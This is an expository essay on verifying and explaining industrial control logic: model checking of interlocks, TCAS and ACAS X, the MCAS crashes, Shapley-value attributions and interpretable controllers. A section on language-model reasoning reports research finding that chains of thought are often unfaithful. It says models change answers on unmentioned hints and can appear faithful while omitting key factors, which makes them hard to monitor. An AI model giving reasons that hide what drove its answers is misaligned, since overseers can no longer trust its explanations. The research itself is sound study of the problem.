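Take an interlock that keeps the tower's heater from running dry. The base level is normal or low, the steam is on or off, and a bypass that disables the interlock for maintenance is on or off. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the two with steam on and a low level are forbidden. The designers write three rules:

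- If the level is low and the bypass is off, the interlock shuts off the steam immediately.
- The operator can turn the steam on only when the level is normal.
- The technician can switch the bypass on only when the steam is off.

The level can rise or fall at any time, and people can always turn off the steam or the bypass. The checker starts with a normal level, no steam and no bypass, lists every state that one event can lead to, and then does the same from each new state.

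| Events so far | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Level normal, steam off, bypass off |
| 1 | Low level only; steam on only; bypass on only |
| 2 | Low level with bypass on; steam on with bypass on |
| 3 | Low level with steam on and bypass on (forbidden) |

The checker prints the path to the forbidden state. The technician switches on the bypass while the steam is off, the operator turns on the steam because the level is normal, and then the level falls and nothing shuts off the steam, even though everyone has obeyed the rules. The designers change the second rule so that the operator can turn on the steam only when the level is normal and the bypass is off, and run the search again. This time it finds five reachable states, none of them forbidden, and stops because there are no new ones to try. This proves that the model cannot reach a forbidden state, whereas tests would have covered only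 the sequences that somebody chose.

Railways use this kind of reasoning on equipment in service. An interlocking is the device that lets a train proceed only when the points on its route are locked and no other train can enter the same track. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) compares it to an elaborate mutual exclusion protocol, which prevents two users from holding the same resource at once. In that project, signalling engineers write the logic in a restricted form of ordinary language in which each sentence has a single meaning, and the researchers are developing ways to verify it formally. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) converts an interlocking's data into a model, combines it with a model of the trains, and runs a model checker on the result.

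Every extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes UK interlockings with around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potential states, which no computer could list. The paper's tool, SafeCap, uses theorem proving instead. If a safety property holds at the start and no single update can break it, it always holds. With about 50 properties and 10,000 possible updates, SafeCap must attempt about 500,000 small proofs, a number that grows only in proportion to the size of the system. The longest reported run took 265 seconds.

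Checking one update at a time can raise an alarm about a state that never occurs. In the corrected tower interlock, the property "the steam is never on while the level is low" fails the check because a falling level would break it if the steam and the bypass were both on. The rules prevent that combination, but the designers have to prove this too, which they can do with the stronger property that the steam is on only when the level is normal and the bypass is off. Iliasov and colleagues found similar cases on real railways, where the logic was safe only because of other rules, sometimes for a different part of the layout. They report these cases to the designers as vulnerabilities because a later change to seemingly unrelated data could remove the protection unnoticed.

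SafeCap had checked 26 interlockings by 2021. Six of these were trials in which it found known errors in minutes, where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks. This account comes from the tool's makers, and at that time SafeCap supplemented manual checks but did not replace any. SafeCap proves that the logic obeys signalling principles, such as the rule that points may move only when the track over them is clear. It does not prove that trains cannot collide, a goal Iliasov and colleagues call "almost hopeless" because trains brake differently and drivers sometimes misjudge a red signal. The belief that the signalling principles prevent accidents rests on expert review, risk assessment and two centuries of running railways.

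### When each rule is readable and the set is not

Rule sets quickly become too large for a person to check in full. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and an engineer who considered one a minute, eight hours a day, would need about ten working years to consider them all. A set of 300 rules contains 44,850 pairs, any of which might conflict, and adding one more rule creates another 300 pairs. De Gasperis and Facchini acknowledge that large sets become hard to maintain, yet their table of advantages and disadvantages lists no drawback under transparency. That is fair for a single rule, but it overlooks how hard it is to predict what several hundred rules will do together.

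Aviation has decades of experience with a large set of hand-written rules. Large airliners worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, instructs them to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) outlines how it works. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation.

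The full logic is much harder to follow than this outline. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that many further rules and settings compensate for sensor errors and variation in how pilots respond. The fragment it prints tests whether ITF.A is less than G.ZTHR, which readers can't interpret without a glossary. They also can't always find out why a rule is there. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) says that TCAS contains rules "whose justification has been lost". Engineers can't safely delete such a rule, even if they can read it, because they don't know what it was for.

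MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999) describes a revision of the rule set with more than 300 changes, which the laboratory evaluated on about two million simulated encounters. The revised rules still had a serious flaw. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented this by reversing its advice to the crew that was following it. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), version 7.0 would not reverse its advice while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude.

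Defenders of rules can fairly say that investigators traced this failure to one identifiable condition, but correcting it in every cockpit took much longer. The European Union's consolidated regulation (2025) made the corrected version 7.1 compulsory from March 2012 and gave older aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Any software would have faced some of this delay, because committees have to agree on a standard and airlines have to refit their fleets. But Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the successor to TCAS, also blame the form of the logic. Changing any part of it can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change needs extensive analysis.

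TCAS has nonetheless been a success. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply.

The successor, ACAS X, does not rely on hand-written rules to choose between climbing and descending. Its developers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a cost to each undesirable outcome, and a computer works out the best advice for each situation. In the version for airliners, a situation s consists of the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The method, dynamic programming, starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. The expected cost of giving advice a in situation s is

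Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best advice a′ in that situation. The sum runs over all possible next situations. In an invented example, a collision has a cost of 10,000 and interrupting the pilots has a cost of 100. If a climb would reduce the chance of collision from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the expected cost is 100 + 200 = 300 with the advice and 1,000 without it, so the system advises the climb. If the climb would only reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost is 110 with the advice and 50 without it, so the system stays silent. The answers fill a table of about 300 megabytes, which the system consults every second.

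Engineers can review the penalties and the assumptions about pilots, but nobody can read through a table of that size. Some of its advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X may delay its advice to avoid giving some instructions it would later have to reverse, because it soon becomes clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

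In the developers' 2012 simulations, the risk of a near mid-air collision was about 46 per cent lower with ACAS X's table than with TCAS, and ACAS X gave 56 per cent fewer instructions when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives a range of 17 to 54 per cent for the reduction in risk, depending on the set of encounters. On approaches to parallel runways, however, the 2012 version issued 2,783 more instructions than TCAS, an increase of over a third, because the developers had left such approaches out of their model, which had much the same effect as forgetting to write a rule. The developers also adjust the table's advice with separately specified penalties, for instance to discourage a descent close to the ground. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airliners carry either TCAS or ACAS X,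 and took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

ACAS X is evidence against using hand-written rules for tasks where the future is uncertain and safety has to be balanced against nuisance alerts. But its developers had an unusually good model of the airspace, based on nine months of radar data from much of the United States. Comparable data on the rare upsets of a single distillation tower are unlikely to exist, so the operators' knowledge may be the best information available.

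### A short rule that depended on one sensor

Size was not the problem with MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. In simplified form, the logic was:

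```
IF   the angle of attack is too high
AND  the flaps are up
AND  the autopilot is off
THEN move the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down
```

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

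The software had worked as written. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know the rule existed. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar fault and respond within seconds, although a bad sensor would set off several other warnings at once. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the single sensor, the missing guidance and the assumptions about pilots among the causes.

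Defenders of rules can answer that this was a failure of review. Anyone who read those four lines could have asked what happens when the reading is wrong, as an engineer can about the tower's level gauge. The fix was also the kind they promise, since the revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. This defence is reasonable, but those who make it concede that a short, deterministic rule is not necessarily safe. A rule's readability also protects only the people who get to read it. A formal proof might not have helped either. If the requirement had been to push the nose down whenever the measured angle was too high, MCAS would have passed, and a model checker could have found the danger only if someone had included a faulty sensor in the model.

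### Modules, proof and a narrow job

One way to manage a large set of rules is to divide it into modules. If 20 conditions fall into four groups of five, and no group depends on another's conditions, there are only 4 × 32 = 128 combinations to consider. UK railways do something similar, according to Iliasov and colleagues, by dividing a large station area among two to four interlockings, each with its own program. The tower is harder to divide because steam affects both the level and the purity. Separate modules for the two would still interact through the process, even if neither used the other's conditions. Engineers can also record the reason for each rule next to the rule, which would at least save their successors from having to work out why it exists, as happened with TCAS.

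Defenders also point to formal proof, which can find interactions that no reviewer thought of. Hand-written rules suit it well because their conditions are already logical statements. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend BDI agents partly because an existing model checker can examine the same code that such an agent runs in operation. However, formal proof also works on other software. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) applies formal verification to ACAS X, whose tables nobody wrote by hand. Katz and colleagues report that neural networks made to compress those tables became an early test case for tools that prove properties of networks, such as that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. Formal proof is therefore a smaller advantage for rules over learned models than it was when only rules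 could be checked this way.

The best reply is to give the rules a narrow job. De Gasperis and Facchini recommend rules for stable, well-understood processes. Railway interlocking and shutting off the steam when the level is low both fit that description, but keeping the tower at its most profitable setting while the feed, weather and prices change does not. An agent for that job would need so many rules and exceptions that engineers could no longer predict its behaviour by reading them, and that predictability was the reason for choosing rules. Some engineers accept this and use rules only to limit what a learned agent may do.

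## The case for explaining a learned model's decisions

Researchers in explainable AI would give a learned model jobs like keeping the tower at its most profitable setting. They argue that an engineer who cannot read the model can still check its decisions if a separate method shows which measurements led to each one, because she knows how the process behaves and will notice a decision made for a bad reason.

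Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, explain why plants need learned models even though people designed the machines and could in principle calculate their behavior. A detailed physical model of every machine would cost too much, a whole production system is too complex to simulate in real time, and companies overhaul their plants every few years without updating the engineering data. Tan and Hoffmann both work for ABB, which sells automation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) makes the related point that many chemical processes perform below their best because they run on hand-written recipes and simple controllers.

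Suppose the network on the tower learned from records in which the plant ran hardest in winter. One of its six inputs is the outdoor temperature, and the network may have learned to add steam in cold weather instead of responding to the higher feed rate. An engineer who sees only its moves will have no reason to object until the plant has a busy summer. If she also sees that outdoor temperature accounts for most of a move, she will object at once, because the weather has little effect on an insulated tower. Kotriwala and colleagues warn of hidden biases like this one, since a biased model can do well on both its training and test data and then fail in the plant.

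### Attributions, counterfactuals and examples

An engineer can find out which measurements led to a move by using feature attribution, which divides the move among the inputs. If the agent has closed the steam valve by 10 points more than usual, the method might attribute 6 of those points to the level and 4 to the feed rate. She can compare this with what she knows about the tower, for instance that a low level is a good reason to close the valve.

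A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the agent would have left the valve alone if the level had been 46 per cent and everything else the same. This gives the engineer something like the threshold in a hand-written rule, although it holds only for the present state. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, a 2023 position paper by Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, draws on social science research to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Any decision has many counterfactuals. A higher feed rate, for instance, might also have kept the valve where it was. The program therefore needs a way to pick the ones worth showing, and it should leave out impossible changes, such as a level that jumps 20 points in a second.

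Example-based explanations help an engineer find out whether anything like the present situation has happened before. A program searches the plant's records for the most similar states and shows what followed. But two states can match on all six measurements and still differ in something no sensor records, such as fouling in a heat exchanger. The similar case also may not have influenced the network.

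*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the ABB-led EXPLAIN research project, describes a power-plant screen that combines three kinds of explanation. When a learned model flags an anomaly, the screen shows which signals contributed most, how those signals should have looked, and whether the plant has had a similar anomaly before.

### Dividing a move among the inputs

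Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the members of a group. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. For an agent, the input readings take the place of the parties, and the payoff is the difference between this move and the agent's average move. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

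φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here C is a set of inputs that does not include i, |C| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over every such set. The function v(C) is the difference between the expected move when only the inputs in C are known and the average move, so the second bracket is the change from adding input i. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in C come before i. An easier way to think of the sum is to reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the expected move, and average each input's changes over all orderings.

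Suppose the agent closes the steam valve 10 points more than it does on average. The tower's level alone accounts for 4 of these points and the feed rate alone for 2, but both together account for all 10. The two inputs can be considered in only two orders.

| Order in which the readings become available | Level adds | Feed rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Level, then feed rate | 4 | 6 |
| Feed rate, then level | 8 | 2 |
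| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

The two values add up to 10, and Shapley values always add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes the move gets zero, and two inputs with the same effect in every combination get equal values. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties, and this proof is the main argument for preferring his values to other attributions.

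But the attributions of 6 and 4 don't show how the agent arrived at its move. The low level accounts for 4 points on its own and the low feed rate for 2. The other 4 points arise only when both are low, and the calculation splits them equally between the two inputs. A different agent might close the valve by 6 points for the level alone, 4 for the feed rate alone and 10 for both, with no combined effect, and have the same attributions. If only the low level is known, the expected move is 4 points for the first agent and 6 for the second, but an engineer cannot tell from the attributions which agent she has. The first agent's extra reaction may well be sensible, because the base empties faster when less liquid is coming in, but she would want to know about it.

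She could look at the values of v instead. Two inputs have only four combinations, counting the one with no readings, but six inputs have 64, and with many more inputs she could not read them all. Programs such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) therefore print one number per input, which they usually estimate instead of calculating v for every combination.

### A compressor agent under examination

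Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, ran such a check on an agent designed to control a tool factory's compressed air. The factory has two variable-speed compressors and one that is either on or off. The researchers trained the agent by trial and error in a simulator, penalising it for electricity use, pressure above the target and switching the on-off compressor too often. Its inputs are the pressure, a forecast of air demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the present load on each compressor. On a representative day of recorded demand, the agent used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's own controller because it kept the pressure lower, but the researchers did not connect it to the real compressors.

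To examine the agent, the researchers held the pressure at several values around 8 bar and raised the forecast demand step by step. The output rose, with jumps where the agent brought in another compressor. They also calculated gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes very slightly, and SHAP values for 120 randomly sampled states. By both measures, pressure had the most influence on the output in every version of the trained agent. Low pressure raised the output and high pressure reduced it, as an engineer would expect.

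For an agent with only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above the pressure and the forecast. An engineer could reject the agent for that reason. But an agent with so little training would also do badly in an ordinary performance test, so this comparison does not show that attributions reveal faults that tests miss.

Even the plausible results are hard to interpret. The SHAP values describe the total output of all the compressors, so if an input led the agent to shift load from one compressor to another without changing the total, its value would be zero. The agent could use the present loads in this way, so their low values may partly reflect the choice to explain the total. Bezold and colleagues leave open whether these inputs matter little. They also found that the on-off compressor tended to lower the agent's output when it was off, which they called counterintuitive,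 and they suggested a possible physical reason. Because experts can often think of such a reason, plausibility is a fairly weak test, especially when the people judging it trained the agent themselves.

### When the reason lies in a later consequence

An agent that acts over time may choose a move for its later effects, even if the move looks wrong now. Attributing the move to the present readings will not reveal this. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish three things an engineer might want explained: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. On the tower, the feed-rate reading affects the valve position, how well the tower runs over the next hour, and any forecast of how well it will run. These effects can differ greatly. If two valve positions are almost equally good, a small change in the feed rate may switch the agent from one to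 the other but hardly affect how well the tower runs.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions but not its performance. Shapley values for the agent's estimate of future reward explain that estimate and are unrelated to how the agent behaves or how well it performs, so an engineer who reads them as reasons for an action will be misled.

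Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, tried explanations of future consequences on a simulated process with four water tanks. Two upper tanks drain into two lower ones, and a learned agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. The pumps and tanks are coupled, so a change that helps one level can disturb the other. About 4,000 seconds into the run, the level in the first lower tank initially moved away from its new target, and an engineer might well have wanted to step in.

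The researchers simulated what would have happened if the pumps had done the opposite. The first tank would no longer have gone the wrong way, but the second would have gone further wrong, and control would have been worse overall. They also split up the agent's expected reward for taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ,ₖ ]

E is the expected value, k numbers the goals (such as the level in each tank), t counts the time steps, and r is the reward for one goal at one step. The split showed that the agent first concentrated on the second tank and later reduced the errors in both.

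The discount factor γ sets how much weight an agent gives to future errors. Kim and colleagues used 0.9 with steps of 20 seconds, so an error 200 seconds ahead has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and one ten minutes ahead about 4 per cent. That may suit small water tanks. In the pulp digesters that the EXPLAIN guidebook describes, a change takes several hours to have a visible effect, and an agent with these settings would give that effect almost no weight. An engineer can work this out from the discount factor and the step length, without any attribution.

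Explanations of this kind need a simulator. If the agent trained in the same simulator, the agent and the explanation will share the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator leaves out fouling, the agent will not account for it, and the explanation will still show the agent's moves turning out well.

Kim and colleagues used language models to match each typed question to a suitable method and put the result into words. The best model matched about 97 per cent of 90 sample questions correctly. The researchers themselves judged the quality of the explanations and did not test them on engineers or operators.

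### Reviewing a model before it goes into service

The EXPLAIN project ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and covered eight industrial uses. In its guidebook, people who know the process contribute at three stages. They give feedback during training, they review the trained model before installation, and the people who use it can correct it afterwards. In the review, experts check whether the model has learned relevant concepts from the data and whether it has picked up misleading biases. A model that inspects circuit boards might have learned to recognise a sticker that workers put on faulty boards. A heat map of the pixels that influenced its decision would show this.

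An explanation review suits engineers better than operators, who have less time. Mendoza and colleagues, who worked with industrial partners, assign a field expert to verify what the model has learned. On the tower, the process engineer could serve as that expert. She could go through attributions for a few dozen states, including start-up and low feed, and compare each with the direction and rough size of the effect she expects. For any that look odd, she could vary the input and see where the decision changes.

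The guidebook recommends judging a model's performance separately from the quality of its explanations, and working on explanations only once the model performs well. It also reports that attributions often reflect correlations, whereas operators think about causes. The 6 points for the level are its effect on the agent's valve setting, but an operator could easily misread them as evidence of how steam affects the level.

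It is harder to say how well the review works. The project concentrated on operators, so the guidebook's findings about users mostly concern them and not the engineers who would approve a model. The guidebook does not report how many models failed their review or whether the experts found faults that ordinary tests had missed. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by the research programme behind the project, four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, which roughly means they worked in a realistic setting. One partner now sells a tool for monitoring vibration, and another uses a visual inspection tool in its own production. The other two prototypes detect anomalies and support operators of flotation, a mineral separation process. All four give people information or advice, so the project offers little evidence about reviewing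 an agent that moves valves itself.

### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. SHAP and gradients also disagreed for the compressor agent in the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast. SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the loads.

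The methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Suppose an agent shuts a valve completely whenever the level is below 45 per cent. At 42 per cent, a slightly higher level changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The Shapley value is large, because at most other levels the valve would be open. Both numbers are correct and useful, but an engineer who doesn't know the difference may conclude from the gradient that the agent ignores the level.

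*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) acknowledges that practitioners have little evidence for deciding which explanation to trust. It proposes using explanations as signals alongside other ways of debugging and verifying a model, a more modest role than many supporters give them. It also proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. This might reduce confusion for engineers, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

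Linked sensors cause a different problem. To calculate v(C), a program has to fill in values for the readings that are not in C. It can draw them from all the values those sensors have recorded, or only from values that are likely given the readings in C. Suppose the tower has two level gauges that always agree, and the network uses gauge A and ignores gauge B. If the program draws only likely values, it can infer gauge A's reading from gauge B's. Each gauge alone then accounts for a 10-point move, and so do both together, which gives attributions of 5 and 5. An engineer might conclude that the agent relies on both gauges and could cope with the failure of one, when it actually depends on a single sensor, as MCAS did.

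If the program draws from all recorded values instead, gauge B correctly gets zero. But this method also produces states that never occur, such as gauge readings that differ by 20 points, and a network that does use both gauges may respond to these in ways it never would in the plant. Kotriwala and colleagues raised this concern about process signals in 2021 and wrote that the effect on attributions "remains unclear", but they did not test it. For the two gauges, the engineer can get a better answer by running the network with gauge A stuck and gauge B correct.

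A more basic objection is that an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the model computed. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that always make the same moves get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. This matters little for a frozen valve controller, since the tower responds only to the valve's moves.

Explaining a model through a simplified copy is riskier. Mendoza and colleagues propose training a decision tree to imitate the original, then using its branches as explanations. A shallow tree is easy to read but less accurate, and a deep one can overwhelm the reader. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single decision. Kotriwala and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it performed poorly on time series, the main kind of data in a plant. Engineers can measure how often a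 copy agrees with the original, but a copy that matches in 99 per cent of recorded states may still differ during upsets, which are rare in the records and which engineers most need to understand. Because such explanations can be unfaithful to the original model, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place.

### Reasons written by language models

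A language model can write out reasons for its own answers, but this may not remove the need for a separate method of explaining them. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a chain of thought is conveniently already in ordinary language, but warns that it is often unfaithful, a judgement based on experiments from 2023. Developers have since released reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that these models were generally more faithful than others, though "still not entirely faithful".

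Researchers cannot directly look up a language model's real reasons, so they look for inconsistencies. They may add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. They can also ask whether pump A is older than pump B, then whether B is older than A, and see whether the model argues for yes both times. Some researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not determine it.

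*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study of three reasoning models found them much more faithful than ordinary models, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. The review also reports that models can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they leave out important factors. An engineer therefore can't assume that a good result on exam questions will hold for maintenance logs.

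An unfaithful reason, one that didn't produce the agent's decision, can still be useful. Suppose an agent recommends replacing a pump's seal and cites increased vibration, but a shift leader's note blaming the seal actually led to the recommendation. The engineer can check the vibration record and approve the repair if the record supports it, regardless of why the agent suggested it. But she can't conclude that the agent will respond to rising vibration when there is no note. To find out, she would have to delete the note and run the agent again, probably several times, because its answers vary.

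## The case for learned models that can be read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models on the grounds that an explanation of a black box cannot be fully accurate. Other researchers have since built readable controllers for wind farms, power grids, reactors and buildings, and measured in simulation how much performance the controllers lose.

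### A perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues that if a simple model is used to explain a complicated one that people still need, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the two models always agreed, people could use the simple one alone. An explanation that agrees with the complicated model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

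A simple model that closely matches another model's predictions may still be an unfaithful explanation of it, because the two may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

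This argument works well against explanations that are themselves models, but less well against other kinds. An engineer who runs the network at different levels can find out exactly when it would have left the steam valve alone. That answer is correct but incomplete. Rudin would call it a summary of the model's predictions, and her objection to summaries is that they can leave out too much to be useful. Her example is an image classifier whose heat maps look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

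An approximate explanation can also expose a real error. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient's condition. She writes that nobody could have missed this with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", so she accepts that explanations can reveal such errors. An explanation that wrongly attributes a valve move to the outdoor temperature wastes an hour of the engineer's time, but when an explanation looks fine, the network may still have a fault in states where the explanation doesn't match it. Explanations are therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out, which is what someone approving an agent needs to do.

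Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes perform better than interpretable models on data with meaningful, named inputs, though many developers accept black boxes for that reason. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

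Her examples are mostly predictions about people, loans or equipment. An agent on the distillation tower must also deal with the effects of its own earlier actions, so her claim needs separate evidence there.

### One curve per input

An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. For two of the tower's inputs, it would be

Δv = β + f₁(level) + f₂(feed rate) + f₁₂(level, feed rate)

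Training fits a constant β and the functions f. The engineer can plot f₁ and f₂ as curves and f₁₂ as a heat map. If the agent closes the valve by an extra 4 points when both readings are low, the heat map shows her that adjustment, whereas Shapley values would split it between the two inputs. The explainable boosting machine, one program for fitting such models, builds each function from many shallow decision trees.

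In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues used this program for Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm commits to a schedule in advance, then pays or receives a price for any deviation in each quarter-hour. When the grid has too much power, the price can be negative, and the farm earns money by producing less than it promised. But nobody knows the final price until the quarter-hour is over. The researchers trained a neural network to choose the farm's output each minute and fitted simpler controllers to imitate it. They then compared the controllers in a simulation, using six months of real data held out of training.

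| Controller | Average cost of deviations (€ per MW per quarter-hour) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | |
| Fixed price thresholds | 1.47 | 54 % |
| Decision tree, two levels deep | 1.21 | 62 % |
| Decision tree, three levels deep | 0.75 | 77 % |
| Additive model with 5 curves and 10 heat maps | 0.36 | 89 % |
| Additive model with 1 curve and 6 heat maps, chosen using expert knowledge | 0.63 | 80 % |
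| The same, trained with more weight on profitable actions | 0.58 | 82 % |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93 % |

Moving from the network to the larger additive model added €0.15 to the cost, and using expert knowledge to remove effects added another €0.27. One of the removed effects made a farm that was below its schedule reduce its output further. This is reasonable if the farm is holding back power on purpose, but if the wind forecast was too high, the farm would follow the forecast's error regardless of what the grid needed. Reading the model led to a worse score here, although it had improved the model in New York. The simulation cannot show whether removing the effects was a mistake, because the researchers did so to let experts justify each action to the grid operator.

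The readable controller, at 82 per cent, has nearly three times the remaining cost of the network, at 93 per cent. For a farm of this size, the difference is about €4.8 million a year, if those six months were typical.

The price curve also showed an especially sharp cut in output between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour. This surprised Bruninx and colleagues, who had expected the controller to cut output more as the price fell. They found that the final price was more likely to end up negative in this range, perhaps because other companies' controllers react only to still lower prices. If so, the sharp cut will stop paying when those companies change their thresholds, and an engineer who has seen the curve can watch for this.

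### Short lists of learned rules

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program checks in order, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. Rudin gives a complete rule list, produced by the program CORELS, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three, and for nobody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

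CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. It found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, but Rudin acknowledges that problems of this kind are generally hard to compute. Simpler methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough.

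A list like this has only a few possible outcomes, so on a plant it would suit diagnosing faults better than controlling a valve. For control, engineers can keep a hand-written procedure and let training set its numbers, as in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. The tower's rule would still close the steam valve when the level was low and falling, but training would choose the threshold, the waiting time and the size of the move, leaving the engineer three numbers to review. The paper claims that this needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and copes better with hard limits. However, training that only sets numbers can't add a missing condition, such as a check on the level gauge.

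### Turning a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the level is below 45 per cent. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, that gives an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error. On a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, one method that trained a tree directly scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

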